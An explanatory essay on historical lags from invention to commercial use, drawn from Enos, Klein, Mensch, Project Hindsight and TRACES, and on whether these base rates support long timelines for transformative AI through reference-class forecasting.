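# The lag from invention to innovation, and whether it applies to AI

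## What is an invention-to-innovation lag, and why does it matter for AI forecasts?

The invention-to-innovation lag is the number of years between the invention of a product or process and its first commercial sale or operation. Economists have measured these lags since the 1950s, mostly by looking up both dates in the histories of well-known products, and many found averages of a decade or more. AI forecasters have since started using these figures too. To estimate when AI will transform the economy, they have to guess how long a new technology takes to get from a working idea to large effects, and the historical lags are among the few relevant measurements available.

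In this literature, an invention is the first conception or laboratory demonstration of a product or process in roughly its usable form. An innovation is the first commercial sale or operation of that invention. A prototype that nobody has sold is still only an invention, even though everyday speech might call it an innovation. Diffusion is the spread of the technology among its possible users after the first commercial use.

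For example, Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, credited the invention of the zipper to W. L. Judson in 1891 and the innovation to the Automatic Hook and Eye Company in 1918. The lag from first conception to first sale was therefore 27 years. This lag excludes diffusion, which is the zipper's later spread to trousers and luggage.

Between invention and innovation, someone must recognise that the invention is worth having, raise capital, acquire a plant, hire managers and workers, and find a market. Enos pointed out that a failure at any of these steps can delay or prevent the innovation. He split technological progress into an "alpha phase", which runs from the invention to the first commercial plant, and a "beta phase", in which units get larger, supporting equipment improves and operators become more skilful. In oil refining, which he studied,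 he judged the later improvements as significant as the original innovations.

First sale is therefore a rather early endpoint for forecasting when a technology will matter. In *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*, Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018) followed 13 products past first sale to widespread use, because they wanted to know when low-carbon technologies might noticeably reduce emissions. They dated widespread use to the year when the number of units in use (or, for power stations, the installed capacity) first reached 20% of its peak, though they conceded that 15% or 50% would also have been defensible.

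The events that a study may choose fall roughly in this order, although a patent can come before or after the prototype:

| Event | What happens | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific finding | Researchers establish the effect on which the technology will rest | A start for studies of how research pays off |
| First idea | Someone conceives the product in roughly its usable form | The usual start for Enos |
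| Patent | The inventor files a claim | A start where the filing is the best dated record, as for some of the refining processes |
| Prototype | A version works in the laboratory | The start for Gross and colleagues |
| First sale or operation | Customers can buy the product, or a commercial plant runs | The end for Enos, a midpoint for Gross and colleagues |
| Break-even | Income from the product has covered the cost of developing it | A possible end for studies of business returns |
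| Widespread use | Use reaches 20% of its peak | The end for Gross and colleagues |

Solar power shows how far apart these events can be. Physicists established the photovoltaic effect, in selenium, in the late 1870s. In 1954 Bell Laboratories made the silicon cell that Gross and colleagues count as the invention, and a year later it used the design in an outdoor module to power telephone lines in Georgia. Gross and colleagues tracked commercial supply to the grid in Germany, where it began 37 years after the cell was made. A study could correctly report a lag of one year, 37 years or more than a century, depending on which events it chose, so a lag means very little unless the study names both events.

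### Forecasting from a reference class

Psychologists have closely studied the step from a table of past lags to a forecast. A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster judges similar enough to a new case to use in forecasting it. The base rate is how often, or how fast, something happened in that class. If a dozen comparable machines took between five and twenty years to go from prototype to first sale, that range is the natural starting point for forecasting the thirteenth.

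In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) distinguished "singular" information, about the case at hand, from "distributional" information, about how similar cases turned out. They found that forecasters rely on singular information even when they have little of it. This leads to what they called the planning fallacy, in which scientists and writers keep underestimating how long a project will take, despite long experience of missing their own deadlines. This happens partly because a plan can be delayed in many ways, each of them unlikely. A building is finished on time only if nothing goes wrong with deliveries, labour, weather or anything else. Someone who thinks through the plan step by step expects none of these problems because each is unlikely, but if ten independent mishaps each have a one-in-ten chance of happening,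 the chance of avoiding them all is only about 35%.

Their remedy was an "external approach", later called the outside view, in which the forecaster asks "how long do such projects usually last?" rather than what might delay this particular project. Focusing on the particular project became known as the inside view through work such as *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, a 1993 paper by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. The paper traced overly optimistic forecasts to anchoring on plans and scenarios.

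The outside view does not require anyone to throw away what is special about the new case. Kahneman and Tversky set out five steps. Choose a reference class. Find the distribution of outcomes in it, including the average. Make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand. Judge how well such intuitions have predicted outcomes in the past, as a correlation ρ between 0 (no better than chance) and 1 (perfect). Then pull the intuitive estimate toward the class average:

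corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Their example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when similar books average 4,000. If the publisher can correctly say which of two manuscripts will sell better 80% of the time, a rough value for ρ is 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, and the corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × 8,000, or 8,800 copies. The same calculation works for lags. If an engineer is sure that a new device will be on sale in three years, similar devices have averaged thirteen, and the engineer's hunches have a correlation of 0.3 with what happens, the corrected forecast is 13 − 0.3 × 10, or ten years.

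The range of past lags matters as much as the typical lag, because moderately good knowledge about a particular case hardly narrows the forecast. Under standard statistical assumptions, the uncertainty about a single case is the spread of the whole class multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between predictions based on that knowledge and the actual lags. A correlation of 0.4 leaves 92% of the original width.

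This procedure almost never predicts an exceptional outcome, even though some outcomes are exceptional. Kahneman and Tversky accepted this objection, but replied that a fallible forecaster can catch a few real exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others, and that this is usually a bad trade. Forecasts that AI will break the historical pattern are the kind the procedure is designed to discount, but that doesn't show that they are wrong.

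Everything so far assumes that the forecaster has picked the right reference class, but any single event belongs to many classes, which give different probabilities. Philosophers knew about this problem long before psychologists took it up. Hans Reichenbach, who named it the "problem of the reference class", saw it as a question about what the probability of a single event could even mean. Working forecasters face a trade-off between a broad class, with plenty of data about cases that may have little in common, and a narrow one, with closely similar cases but perhaps only three of them. Kahneman and Tversky used the time by which a novel product will reach the market as one example of a forecast for which a reference class is hard to find, because the instances looked too different from each other to compare.

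Kahneman kept the same condition in a later account in the McKinsey Quarterly, where he wrote that the outside view shows roughly where the answer lies, provided that the class is properly chosen. He defended this on general grounds rather than by his own experience on a team writing a curriculum. His colleague Seymour had compared the team with others and produced a grim forecast that proved spectacularly accurate, but Kahneman put the accuracy down to a fluke. Planners have adopted the outside view on the same general grounds. Bent Flyvbjerg's *From Nobel Prize to project management* (2006) quotes the American Planning Association's advice to use reference class forecasting alongside traditional methods, especially for non-routine projects. A planner with a new railway can look up other railways, but it is much less clear whether an AI forecaster should look up every invention since the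 steam engine, the few technologies that reached into the whole economy, or only software.

### The argument for long AI timelines

The forecast concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the economy and society on a scale comparable to the industrial revolution. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) trace the idea to a 2016 definition by Holden Karnofsky. They note that forecasters often use a measurable version, such as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive work.

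The argument from historical lags to a late date for transformative AI runs as follows:

1. Past technologies usually took a decade or more to go from invention to first commercial use, and longer still to reach widespread use.
2. AI is a technology of that kind, so the same base rates apply to it.
3. The key ideas behind transformative AI are recent, or nobody has had them yet.
4. Therefore transformative AI is probably decades away.

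The first two premises give the length of the wait, and the third determines when it begins. The date of transformation is the year of the last key idea, plus the lag from that idea to first commercial use, plus the years of diffusion. With an illustrative lag of ten years and twenty years of diffusion, transformation would come in 2047 if the last key idea was the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that today's language models are based on. It would come in 2065 if an essential idea is still missing and is found in 2035. If the existing ideas are enough and the historical waits don't apply, the sum gives no reason to expect a long delay.

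The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the fullest recent defence of the first two premises in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They apply the economists' scheme to AI. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models; innovation is the development of products that people and businesses can use; adoption and diffusion follow. Electricity, computers and the internet each took several decades to go through this sequence, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to do the same. Their argument does not need the third premise, because they hold that the effects of AI will arrive slowly even if progress in methods becomes arbitrarily fast. They attribute the delay to building applications and to the pace at which organisations change. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated this position in *The missing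 quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They call advanced AI transformative, but expect human and organisational change to limit the speed of transformation more than capabilities do.

There are two arguments for long timelines, and evidence against one may not weaken the other. For example, showing that present methods are enough for human-level performance would not affect Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, but it would show that no key idea is missing. The third premise would still hold in its weaker form, that the key ideas are recent, but the lag would be counted from a past date, such as 2017, instead of from a future discovery.

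Tables of invention and innovation dates, like the one that includes the zipper, support the first premise directly, so doubts about the tables weaken it. One problem is survivorship bias. Historians write about inventions that succeeded, and those that never reached a market drop out of the average. Recent data also leave out the slowest inventions, which haven't reached the market yet. This is called right truncation, and it can make lags appear to shrink when they have not. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) puts the time from breakthrough to product at fourteen years for electricity and six for both computing and AI, with about four more years in each case from product to standard. The computing figure bears on the first premise because six years is well short of a decade. The AI figure bears on the second because it suggests that AI resembles computing more than electricity.

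Most of the remaining evidence concerns whether AI is the same kind of technology. Studies of what caused past lags can show whether inventors mostly waited for factories, clinical trials or some missing part, and one can then ask whether AI developers have to wait for anything similar. Earlier software provides a narrower class for comparison, and figures on use at work and at home test the part of the claim about diffusion. Sarma and colleagues report that productivity gains across US manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They warn against assuming the same gap for AI, since cloud services can distribute software almost instantly and a sufficiently capable system might help with its own deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor answer the point about distribution by distinguishing availability from use. Even if a free product reaches everyone overnight,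 people will still need time to change their workflows and learn to avoid its risks.

The third premise, about missing ideas, is a technical claim that historical dates can't settle. Relevant evidence includes what present systems can do, whether existing methods keep improving or stall, and whether AI is speeding up AI research, since any missing ideas would then arrive sooner.

Surveys of experts offer rival estimates of the conclusion, not evidence for any of the premises, and their results depend heavily on which end event the question names. In the large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to deploy the machines. The RAND researchers therefore separate three end events: the first existence of a capability, its deployment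 in widely used products, and the onset of measurable effects on society. Someone who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

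## What did mid-twentieth-century economists find?

The premise that inventions usually take a decade or more to reach the market comes mostly from lists of dates that economists and managers compiled between the 1950s and the early 1980s. Enos's list is the most useful because he printed every date, so anyone can redo his calculations. One of his two samples consisted of nine processes from his doctoral research on oil refining, and the other of 35 assorted products and processes whose dates he found in other people's histories.

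### Nine ways to make gasoline

Refiners make gasoline from heavy oil by "cracking" it, splitting its large molecules into smaller ones that burn well in car engines. Standard Oil of Indiana ran the first commercially successful process in 1913, and the industry had introduced eight more by 1950. For each process, Enos looked for the one or two inventions that first revealed the general idea and counted the years from then to the first commercial operation.

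| Process | Invention | First commercial operation | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burton | Cracking under pressure, 1889 | 1913 | 24 |
| | Cracking only a narrow fraction of the oil, 1910 | 1913 | 3 |
| Holmes-Manley | Continuous cracking, 1909 | 1920 | 11 |
| Dubbs | Continuous cracking, 1909 | 1922 | 13 |
| | Recirculating the uncracked oil, 1919 | 1922 | 3 |
| Tube and Tank | Continuous cracking, 1909 | 1922 | 13 |
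| Cross | Continuous cracking, 1915 | 1920 | 5 |
| Houdry | Cracking with a catalyst, 1927 | 1936 | 9 |
| Fluid | Fluidised bed of powdered catalyst, 1929 | 1942 | 13 |
| T.C.C. (elevator) | Moving bed of catalyst, 1936 | 1944 | 8 |
| T.C.C. and Houdriflow (gas lift) | Lifting the catalyst with gas, 1937 | 1950 | 13 |

Enos printed a mean lag of 12.8 years for the nine processes and 11.0 years for the eleven inventions treated separately. The intervals in his table average 12.1 years (counting from the earlier invention where a process has two) and 10.5 years. He seems to have got 12.8 by dividing the total for all eleven intervals, 115 years, by nine. He also understated the standard deviations, which measure how widely the lags scatter around the mean, printing 3.0 and 4.6 years where the table gives about 5 and 6. His medians of 13 and 11 years are correct.

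These slips matter less than the choice of which invention to count from. Two English chemists, J. Dewar and B. Redwood, patented cracking under pressure in 1889. Around 1910 W. M. Burton, a refinery manager, and his assistant had the idea of feeding in only the part of the crude oil that boils between kerosene and heavy fuel oil, and they designed the apparatus to do it. The lag for the Burton process is therefore either 24 years or three. Counting from the latest invention behind each of the nine processes, instead of the earliest, lowers the mean lag from 12.1 years to 8.7. An innovation may also combine several new elements, each with its own inventor, and any of them may have origins in still earlier work. Enos himself called his selection "quite arbitrary" and the accuracy of the data questionable.

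No one worked steadily on these inventions throughout the lag, either. W. W. Odell, an independent inventor and consultant, applied for a patent on the fluidised bed in 1929, but no application extended the idea to catalytic cracking until 1936. By then Eugene Houdry had a catalytic process running commercially, and a group of oil companies led by Standard Oil of New Jersey wanted a way around his patents. So they did most of the development in about five years of the 13-year lag, from 1938 to 1942.

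Enos chose all nine processes because they were very successful, so his sample contains no process that a refiner worked on for fifteen years and then abandoned. He estimated that the processes, excluding Holmes-Manley, cost roughly $60 million to develop and returned about $2.2 billion.

### Thirty-five products, and why the average misleads

For the larger sample, Enos picked cases whose dates were easy to find, and counted from first conception to first commercial use or sale. The list runs from eighteenth-century spinning machines and steam engines to nylon, radar and the ball-point pen. The mean lag was 13.6 years with a standard deviation of 16.3, and 13.6 is the figure that a forecaster looking for a base rate is likely to take away. Sorting the 35 lags gives a rather different impression:

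| Lag | Number of cases | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 years | 6 | Freon refrigerants, DDT, the long-playing record |
| 5 to 9 years | 15 | Streptomycin, the ball-point pen, the safety razor |
| 10 to 14 years | 8 | Nylon, radar, xerography |
| 22 to 27 years | 3 | Television, electric precipitation, the zipper |
| 53 to 79 years | 3 | The cotton picker, the gyro-compass, the fluorescent lamp |

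The median is eight years. Twenty-one of the 35 products took less than ten years, and only eight took longer than the mean. The cotton picker (53 years), the gyro-compass (56) and the fluorescent lamp (79) raise the mean, accounting for 188 of the 477 years in the sample. Without them, the mean falls to nine years, but the median falls only half a year, to seven and a half.

The distribution is skewed to the right. Most lags cluster at the low end and a few are much longer, because a lag can't be shorter than zero but has no upper limit.

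Enos had reasoned beforehand that lags might not look like this. Suppose that many steps lead from invention to first sale, one after another, that each takes a random amount of time drawn from the same distribution, and that a delay in one has no effect on the next. The total lag then tends toward a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, almost regardless of how long single steps tend to take. For example, a single die lands on each number equally often, but the total of twenty dice is usually close to 70. In a normal distribution the mean and the median are the same, so either would serve as the typical lag.

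The 35 lags don't fit a normal distribution. A normal curve with a mean of 13.6 and a standard deviation of 16.3 would put about a fifth of all lags below zero, which would mean those products went on sale before they were invented. Enos recognised that these figures were unlikely for a normal distribution, though he thought the cracking sample was too small to judge either way. He saw that the poor fit might arise because his model treated every lag as the same constant plus random error. The constant could vary with the industry, its stage of development and the size of the market, and his list mixed industries and centuries.

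The assumption about the steps is also doubtful. If one step takes fifty years, adding the others hardly changes the total. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because a missing part also deters investors and customers.

In a footnote, Enos described a distribution that fits his lags better, although he was discussing the probability that an innovation happens at all. An innovation fails if any of its steps fails, so its probability is found by multiplying the chances of success at each step, whereas the lag is found by adding up times. Multiplying many random amounts leads to a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve and the values themselves have a long tail to the right. A log-normal curve fitted to the 35 lags has a median of 8.8 years and a mean of about 13, reasonably close to the actual 8 and 13.6. One would expect this if obstacles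 multiplied the time needed, for instance if an immature technology made every later step take twice as long. But 35 cases are too few to establish that, and other skewed curves might fit as well.

The choice between mean and median changes the forecast. With a correlation of 0.3, Kahneman and Tversky's correction turns an engineer's three-year guess into 10.4 years if the class average is Enos's mean, but 6.5 years if it is his median. The median better indicates when a single product will have an even chance of being on sale. Someone who finances many projects would care more about the mean, because the few very long waits cost money too.

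A long tail also means a product that hasn't appeared after ten years may be nearly ready or may be waiting for something that will take decades to arrive. Of the fourteen Enos products that took ten years or more, eight were on sale by the fourteenth year, but the other six took between 22 and 79 years, which brings the average for all fourteen to almost 26.

### Did the kind of technology or the inventor's role matter?

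Enos looked "casually" at his list and thought that mechanical innovations took the least time, chemical and pharmaceutical ones somewhat more, and electronic ones the most. He gave no figures for the groups and did not say which products belonged to each. One plausible sorting matches his order, with medians of six years for 15 mechanical cases, seven for nine chemical and pharmaceutical ones, and eight for 11 electrical and electronic ones. That sorting treats shell moulding, a foundry method, as mechanical. Treating it as chemical lowers the chemical median to six years and raises the mechanical one to seven and a half, which makes the chemical group the fastest. Because the ranking changes when one case is reclassified, it is too weak to support a separate base rate for each kind of technology.

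Enos had better evidence for his other observation, that lags were shorter when inventors tried to bring their own products to market. In five of his cases the innovating firm bears the inventor's name (Gillette, Hargreaves, Watt, Vickers and Harwood), with lags of five to eleven years. In the three cases with the longest lags, a company that the inventor had not founded took up the idea at least 50 years later. The cracking processes show the same pattern. Burton, Houdry and Carbon Dubbs, who all helped to commercialise their inventions, waited three, nine and three years. The six inventions whose inventors Enos listed as having little or no connection with the innovating firm took 13 years on average.

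Some of the ten-year difference comes from the date from which the lag is measured, so an inventor's involvement doesn't necessarily save ten years. Inventors who go into business tend to have something close to a working product, while someone who has only demonstrated a principle may have nothing to sell. Burton and Carbon Dubbs also came late to their processes, adding the last idea to work that others had begun two decades earlier in Burton's case and one decade earlier in Dubbs's.

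### The case histories behind the lists

Enos took 23 of his 35 cases from a single book, *The Sources of Invention* (Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman, 1969), first published in 1958. It contains short histories of important inventions of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. The first edition had 51 and the second added ten, according to the bookseller Schweitzer Online. Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman wanted to know whether large research laboratories had replaced the lone inventor as the source of new ideas, and how the conditions for invention had changed. They weren't trying to measure lags. According to an article published by the free-market think tank FEE, they found that inventions arise in too many ways for simple generalisations, but that more than half of their cases counted as individual invention.

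The book by Jewkes, Sawers and Stillerman has plenty of detail on who did what, but it doesn't always contain an obvious date for the invention. The zipper, for which Enos gave a lag of 27 years, is an example. The book's chapter *Zip Fastener* describes the patents Whitcomb Judson filed in 1891 and 1894 on a series of separate fasteners for shoes, each with two interlocking parts, which the wearer could close by hand or with a movable guide. A later inventor turned this into a practical product. Enos's dating rule required the invention to have been conceived "in substantially its commercial form", and it is debatable whether Judson had done that in 1891. A stricter reader of the same chapter would date the invention later and get a shorter lag.

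Other writers on lags drew on the same histories, so their samples overlap with Enos's. When they report similar averages, the agreement is partly due to these shared sources and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

### Bright's proposition and Klein's tables

The claim that radical innovations take ten to twenty-five years goes back to James Bright, who wrote about the management of innovation in the 1960s. L. Edward Klein, in *From Invention to Commercialization* (1977), reports Bright's proposition that the full process usually takes more than ten years and that twenty-five years is not uncommon. He preferred "proposition" to "law" because there were exceptions, some of them important. Klein was director of licensing at the chemical company Monsanto and wanted to inform the debate over how long patents should last, where long lags support the case for long patents. He restricted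 the proposition to "radical" innovations, but admitted that the word's meaning varies between institutions.

Bright and Klein ended the lag later than Enos did, in the first year when income from the product covered that year's expenses. By then the product has been on sale for some time but has not yet earned back what the company spent on research and development.

The lag for xerography depends on which dates are chosen. Enos counted 13 years, from Chester Carlson's invention in 1937 to the first sale by the Haloid Corporation in 1950. Bright counted a little over 20, from 1934, when Carlson began work, until the business broke even for the year, sometime between 1955 and 1957. Even then, customers were using the process to make plates for lithographic printing. The office copier, which had been Carlson's goal, took about five more years. Estimates for nuclear power vary similarly. Grubler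 (1997), in *Time for a Change*, counts 16 years from Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago to the first commercial electricity at Shippingport, Pennsylvania. Klein, who counted until the industry was profitable, put the figure at more than 20.

Klein supported the proposition with several tables. One lists 20 major chemical innovations from Jewkes and colleagues' case histories, partly through an earlier compilation by Alfred Brown. Klein wrote that fewer than half of them took less than ten years, but 11 of the 20 in the table did. The lags range from three years for DDT to 39 for silicones, with a mean of about ten years and a median of eight, the same median as in Enos's list.

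That match is less impressive because seven of the 20 products are also in Enos's list. For six of the seven, Klein's year of "commercial success" is the same as Enos's year of first sale, including 1939 for nylon and 1953 for the polyester fibre Terylene. Klein conceded that he had to estimate some of these years because the histories often gave no information on profits. So although he defined a later endpoint, much of this table seems to measure the lag to first sale.

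The invention dates agree less well. Enos and Klein both dated the arrival of crease-resistant fabrics on the market to 1932, but Enos dated the invention to 1918 and Klein to 1929, so the lag is 14 years in Enos's list and three in Klein's.

Klein reports that more than half of his 27 electrical and mechanical innovations took more than ten years. With the nine slow chemical cases, that makes at least 23 of his 47 innovations. Bright's "usually" may be just about right for this collection, but "roughly half" would be safer.

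Klein's most independent evidence came from inside Monsanto. The company gave him dates for seven of its own projects, from first conception to commercial success:

| Monsanto project | First conception | Commercial success | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AstroTurf door mats | 1965 | 1971 | 6 |
| Skydrol hydraulic fluid | 1948 | 1955 | 7 |
| Herbicides for early grasses | 1950 | 1960 | 10 |
| AstroTurf stadium surfaces | 1963 | 1973 | 10 |
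| Cerex non-woven fabric | 1963 | 1973 | 10 |
| Acrilan acrylic fibre | 1943 | 1962 | 19 |
| Polyelectrolytes | 1943 | 1965 | 22 |

The mean lag for Monsanto's seven successes is 12 years, and the median is ten. These figures don't depend on a historian's reading of old events, and they include a door mat, a product too minor for a book of great inventions. But seven is a very small sample, and Klein did not explain how Monsanto chose the seven. He also cited nine innovations that the research institute Battelle had studied, with an average lag of 18 years.

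### Mensch and the longer estimates

The German economist Gerhard Mensch found much longer lags in a 1975 book on technological stagnation. Grubler reports that the typical lag in Mensch's data was about 15 to 40 years. Mensch wanted to show that major innovations come in clusters and that this helps explain long waves of growth and depression. He therefore counted only what he called basic innovations and left out improvements to existing ones. Kleinknecht explains in *Basic Innovations, Radically New Products, Major Innovations* (1987) that the category covered new processes as well as new products such as television, penicillin and the helicopter.

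Grubler describes the evidence as several hundred major innovations over two centuries, but other economists who worked with Mensch's data give smaller numbers. Haustein and Neuwirth (1982), in *Long Waves in World Industrial Production, Energy Consumption, Innovations, Inventions, and Patents*, counted 90 cases in Mensch's list and added others to make 182. They usually dated the invention to the first major patent application and the innovation to first production or market introduction, and found a mean lag of 30.2 years with a standard deviation of 26.1.

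Their lags are almost certainly skewed as well, since a normal curve with those figures would put about one lag in eight below zero. If the lags follow a log-normal curve, the median estimated from the two published figures would be around 23 years, which gives a rough idea of how far the longest cases may have raised the average. Haustein and Neuwirth also looked for cycles in the yearly numbers of inventions and innovations, weighted by importance, and found that innovations trailed inventions by 27 years. Both series came from the same 182 pairs of dates, so this isn't a second measurement of the lag.

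Mensch's data had a poor reception. Kleinknecht, in *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (1987), recounts that Clark and colleagues questioned whether Mensch's source was representative, how he selected his cases and how he dated the innovations. The last objection directly affects the lags. After comparing several lists, Kleinknecht accepted that Mensch had missed basic innovations in some periods, though he still found evidence of waves. He also noticed that the lists often gave different years for the same innovation, usually only a few years apart, which would matter little for a 30-year average. But the compilers sometimes meant different events, so one might date the steamship from its first commercial success and another from its first Atlantic crossing.

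### Comparing like with like

The averages that these writers published run from about ten years to 30. The medians are closer together, at least in the samples small enough to check by hand:

| Sample | Cases | End event | Mean lag | Median lag | Cases under ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enos, cracking processes | 9 | First commercial operation | 12.1 | 13 | 3 |
| Enos, products and processes | 35 | First commercial application or sale | 13.6 | 8 | 21 |
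| Klein, chemicals | 20 | Commercial success, often the year of first sale | 10.1 | 8 | 11 |
| Klein, Monsanto projects | 7 | Commercial success | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Haustein and Neuwirth, basic innovations | 182 | First production or market introduction | 30.2 | Perhaps 23 | Unknown |

In the four samples from Enos and Klein, the median lag is between eight and 13 years. Bright's higher range is compatible with this because he measured to a later endpoint. Xerography took five to seven years after its first sale to cover its annual costs. One case can't show that this was typical, but if it was, a product that took eight years to reach its first sale would have a lag of 13 to 15 years by Bright's measure.

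Skew and endpoints can't explain why Haustein and Neuwirth found longer lags than Enos. Even their estimated median is nearly three times his, though they measured the lag to about the same event. Most of the gap must come from which inventions they included and how early they dated them. Innovations that create whole industries may take longer than ball-point pens and door mats, which would make the longer figure more relevant to a technology expected to change the entire economy. People who compile lists of epoch-making innovations may also trace them further back.

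The first premise of the argument for long AI timelines therefore needs more careful wording. "A decade or more" describes the mean lag to first sale in these samples, and probably the typical lag to annual profitability, but most of the products in Enos's larger list went on sale less than ten years after invention. A forecaster using that list as the reference class should expect about eight years between invention and first sale, with a one-in-six chance of more than twenty.

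## How long did it take for research to reach use?

Enos and Klein measured the lag from when someone had an idea for a product in roughly its usable form. The key ideas in the argument for long AI timelines may come earlier than that, because an idea in AI often appears as a research result before anyone has a product in mind. A forecaster who starts from such a result also needs to know how long research takes to reach use. American government agencies began to measure this in the 1960s, mainly to find out whether the research they funded was worth the money.

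### Project Hindsight

The US Defense Department began its study in 1965, when critics were asking what it had bought with the roughly $10 billion it spent on research in science and technology between 1945 and 1963. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) covered 20 pieces of military equipment, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a howitzer, a transport aircraft and a navigation satellite.

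Teams of scientists and engineers compared each system with the older one it replaced, looking for knowledge that the older system had not used. They asked the designers for the source of each new idea, then traced the idea back, source by source, to its originator. Each step was a "research or exploratory development event", meaning that someone had a novel idea and then examined or tested it. Improving on the howitzer's predecessor took only five to seven of these events, while improving on the first version of the Minuteman missile to produce the second took about 50. The teams documented 710 events in all, which they thought was between a third and a half of what a more thorough search would have found.

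The teams classed an event as science if it was theory or experiment about natural phenomena, and as technology if someone developed a material needed for some function, showed that an untried principle could do a particular job, or measured how a material behaved because a designer needed to know. They classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. The 91% seems to include a separate class for engineering, which covered new uses of established principles. In 98% of the science events, the scientist's main motive was a known practical need. The teams found only two cases in which recent science had suggested a fundamentally new way of doing something: the thermal battery, and the transistor with its solid-state relatives.

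The nine-year lag that people quote from Hindsight is the median time from a scientific event to the use of the new knowledge in designing a weapon. It applies only to "directed" research, which set out to solve a specific problem. For undirected research, done to extend knowledge, the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering said only that the transfer could take 20 years or more.

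The nine-year figure rests on at most about 64 events, nine per cent of the 710. It also stops at the weapon's design, before the weapon was built. The C-141A transport aircraft, for example, entered service about three and a half years after the contract for its development. If other weapons took as long, the lag from scientific event to service would be 12 or 13 years.

A more serious problem is that the teams' rules made long lags impossible to observe. They generally traced technology back no further than 1945, and if the older system had used a cruder version of the same technology, they stopped at the date of that system. For science, they accepted some events as early as 1935. Development of the Hound Dog missile began in 1956, so the longest lag they could have recorded for it was about 11 years for technology and 21 for science. For the C-141A, whose contract dates from 1961, the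 limits were 16 and 26 years. The median would probably have been higher than nine years if the teams had counted older science.

About a third of the events happened after design had begun. For the improved Minuteman, 60% came after development started. In at least three projects, including the C-141A, officials had approved development on the assurance that the necessary knowledge was already available, but the dates of the events showed that it wasn't. In these cases, the research was a response to the project. The lag from research to use didn't delay the engineers at the start, because they found out what they needed to know only as they went along.

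### TRACES and the age of the ingredients

The early results of Hindsight, circulated in 1966, were awkward for the National Science Foundation, the US agency that funds research without a particular application in mind. The foundation commissioned a reply from the Illinois Institute of Technology, and TRACES (Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science) appeared in 1968.

TRACES examined five civilian innovations: the contraceptive pill, the videotape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ferrites (compounds used in early computer memories) and matrix isolation (a laboratory technique for trapping short-lived molecules in a frozen gas). It followed each one back as far as possible, in some cases to the 1850s. It also sorted the events differently, into three categories. "Non-mission" research was a search for knowledge without special regard for its application. "Mission-oriented"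 research developed information for a specific application, before there was a prototype. Development and application covered prototypes and engineering for the market.

About 70% of the events were non-mission research. They were most frequent between 20 and 30 years before the innovation, whereas mission-oriented work came later:

| Years before the innovation | Non-mission events that had already happened | Mission-oriented events that had already happened |
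|---|---|---|
| 30 | 30% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 38% |
| 10 | 85% | 62% |

Reading between the rows, the typical non-mission event came about 25 years before the innovation and the typical mission-oriented event about 15.

These figures give the age of the findings that went into a finished innovation, so they don't show that a new finding has to wait 25 years. If a product needs ten findings, it can't appear until the last one is made, and the other nine will all be older, some by decades. The history of ferrites begins with work on crystal chemistry in 1895, continues through telecommunications, ceramics and the theory of magnetism with gaps of many years, and reaches its busiest period in the 1930s. The first commercial use came in the early 1950s, when computers arrived, but the 1895 work wasn't done with computer memory in mind.

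Tracing backwards also introduces survivorship bias, so neither study can give the chance that a particular piece of research will be in use after 10 or 25 years. Forecasters need that probability to assess a new result.

### Why the two studies disagreed

Hindsight seemed to show that undirected science contributed almost nothing to new weapons, while TRACES seemed to show that it contributed most of what went into new products. Applying Hindsight's rules to the ferrites shows how two honest studies could reach such different results.

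If a Hindsight team had studied a computer memory designed in 1952, it would have excluded everything before 1935, including the crystal chemistry of 1895 and some of the busiest years. If the computer had replaced an earlier model that already had a ferrite memory, the team would have counted only the improvements since that model. It would then have classified the remaining work. If a physicist had measured the magnetic properties of a ferrite because a designer needed the numbers, the team would have classified the work as technology. The TRACES researchers would have asked about the physicist's motive instead, and could have called the work non-mission research unless it was for a specific application concept. Work by a physicist with a general hope of being useful to the electronics industry might therefore be "directed" in Hindsight and "non-mission" in TRACES.

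The TRACES percentages give a rough estimate of how much of the disagreement comes from the time window alone. If the researchers had ignored everything more than 20 years before each innovation, they would have lost 70% of the non-mission events but only 38% of the mission-oriented ones. Assuming that development work came no earlier than mission-oriented research, the non-mission share would have fallen from 70% to between 41% and 53%. That is a large drop, but the share is still far above Hindsight's, where undirected research accounted for perhaps one or two of the 64 science events. So most of the gap must come from the choice of cases and how the researchers classified events.

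The choice of cases probably matters a great deal. Hindsight dealt mostly with improved versions of existing technologies, Enos's beta phase. TRACES dealt with new technologies and stopped counting at the innovation, so it left out all later engineering. Science may well supply the principle of a new technology and then contribute little to later models. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering came close to conceding this. It expected that in a study of the first atomic bomb, by contrast, a few events in physics would account for most of the result, and it described undirected science as immensely valuable on a scale of 50 years or more. If its teams had counted every use of Newton's laws or Maxwell's equations, the total would have far exceeded the number of recent events.

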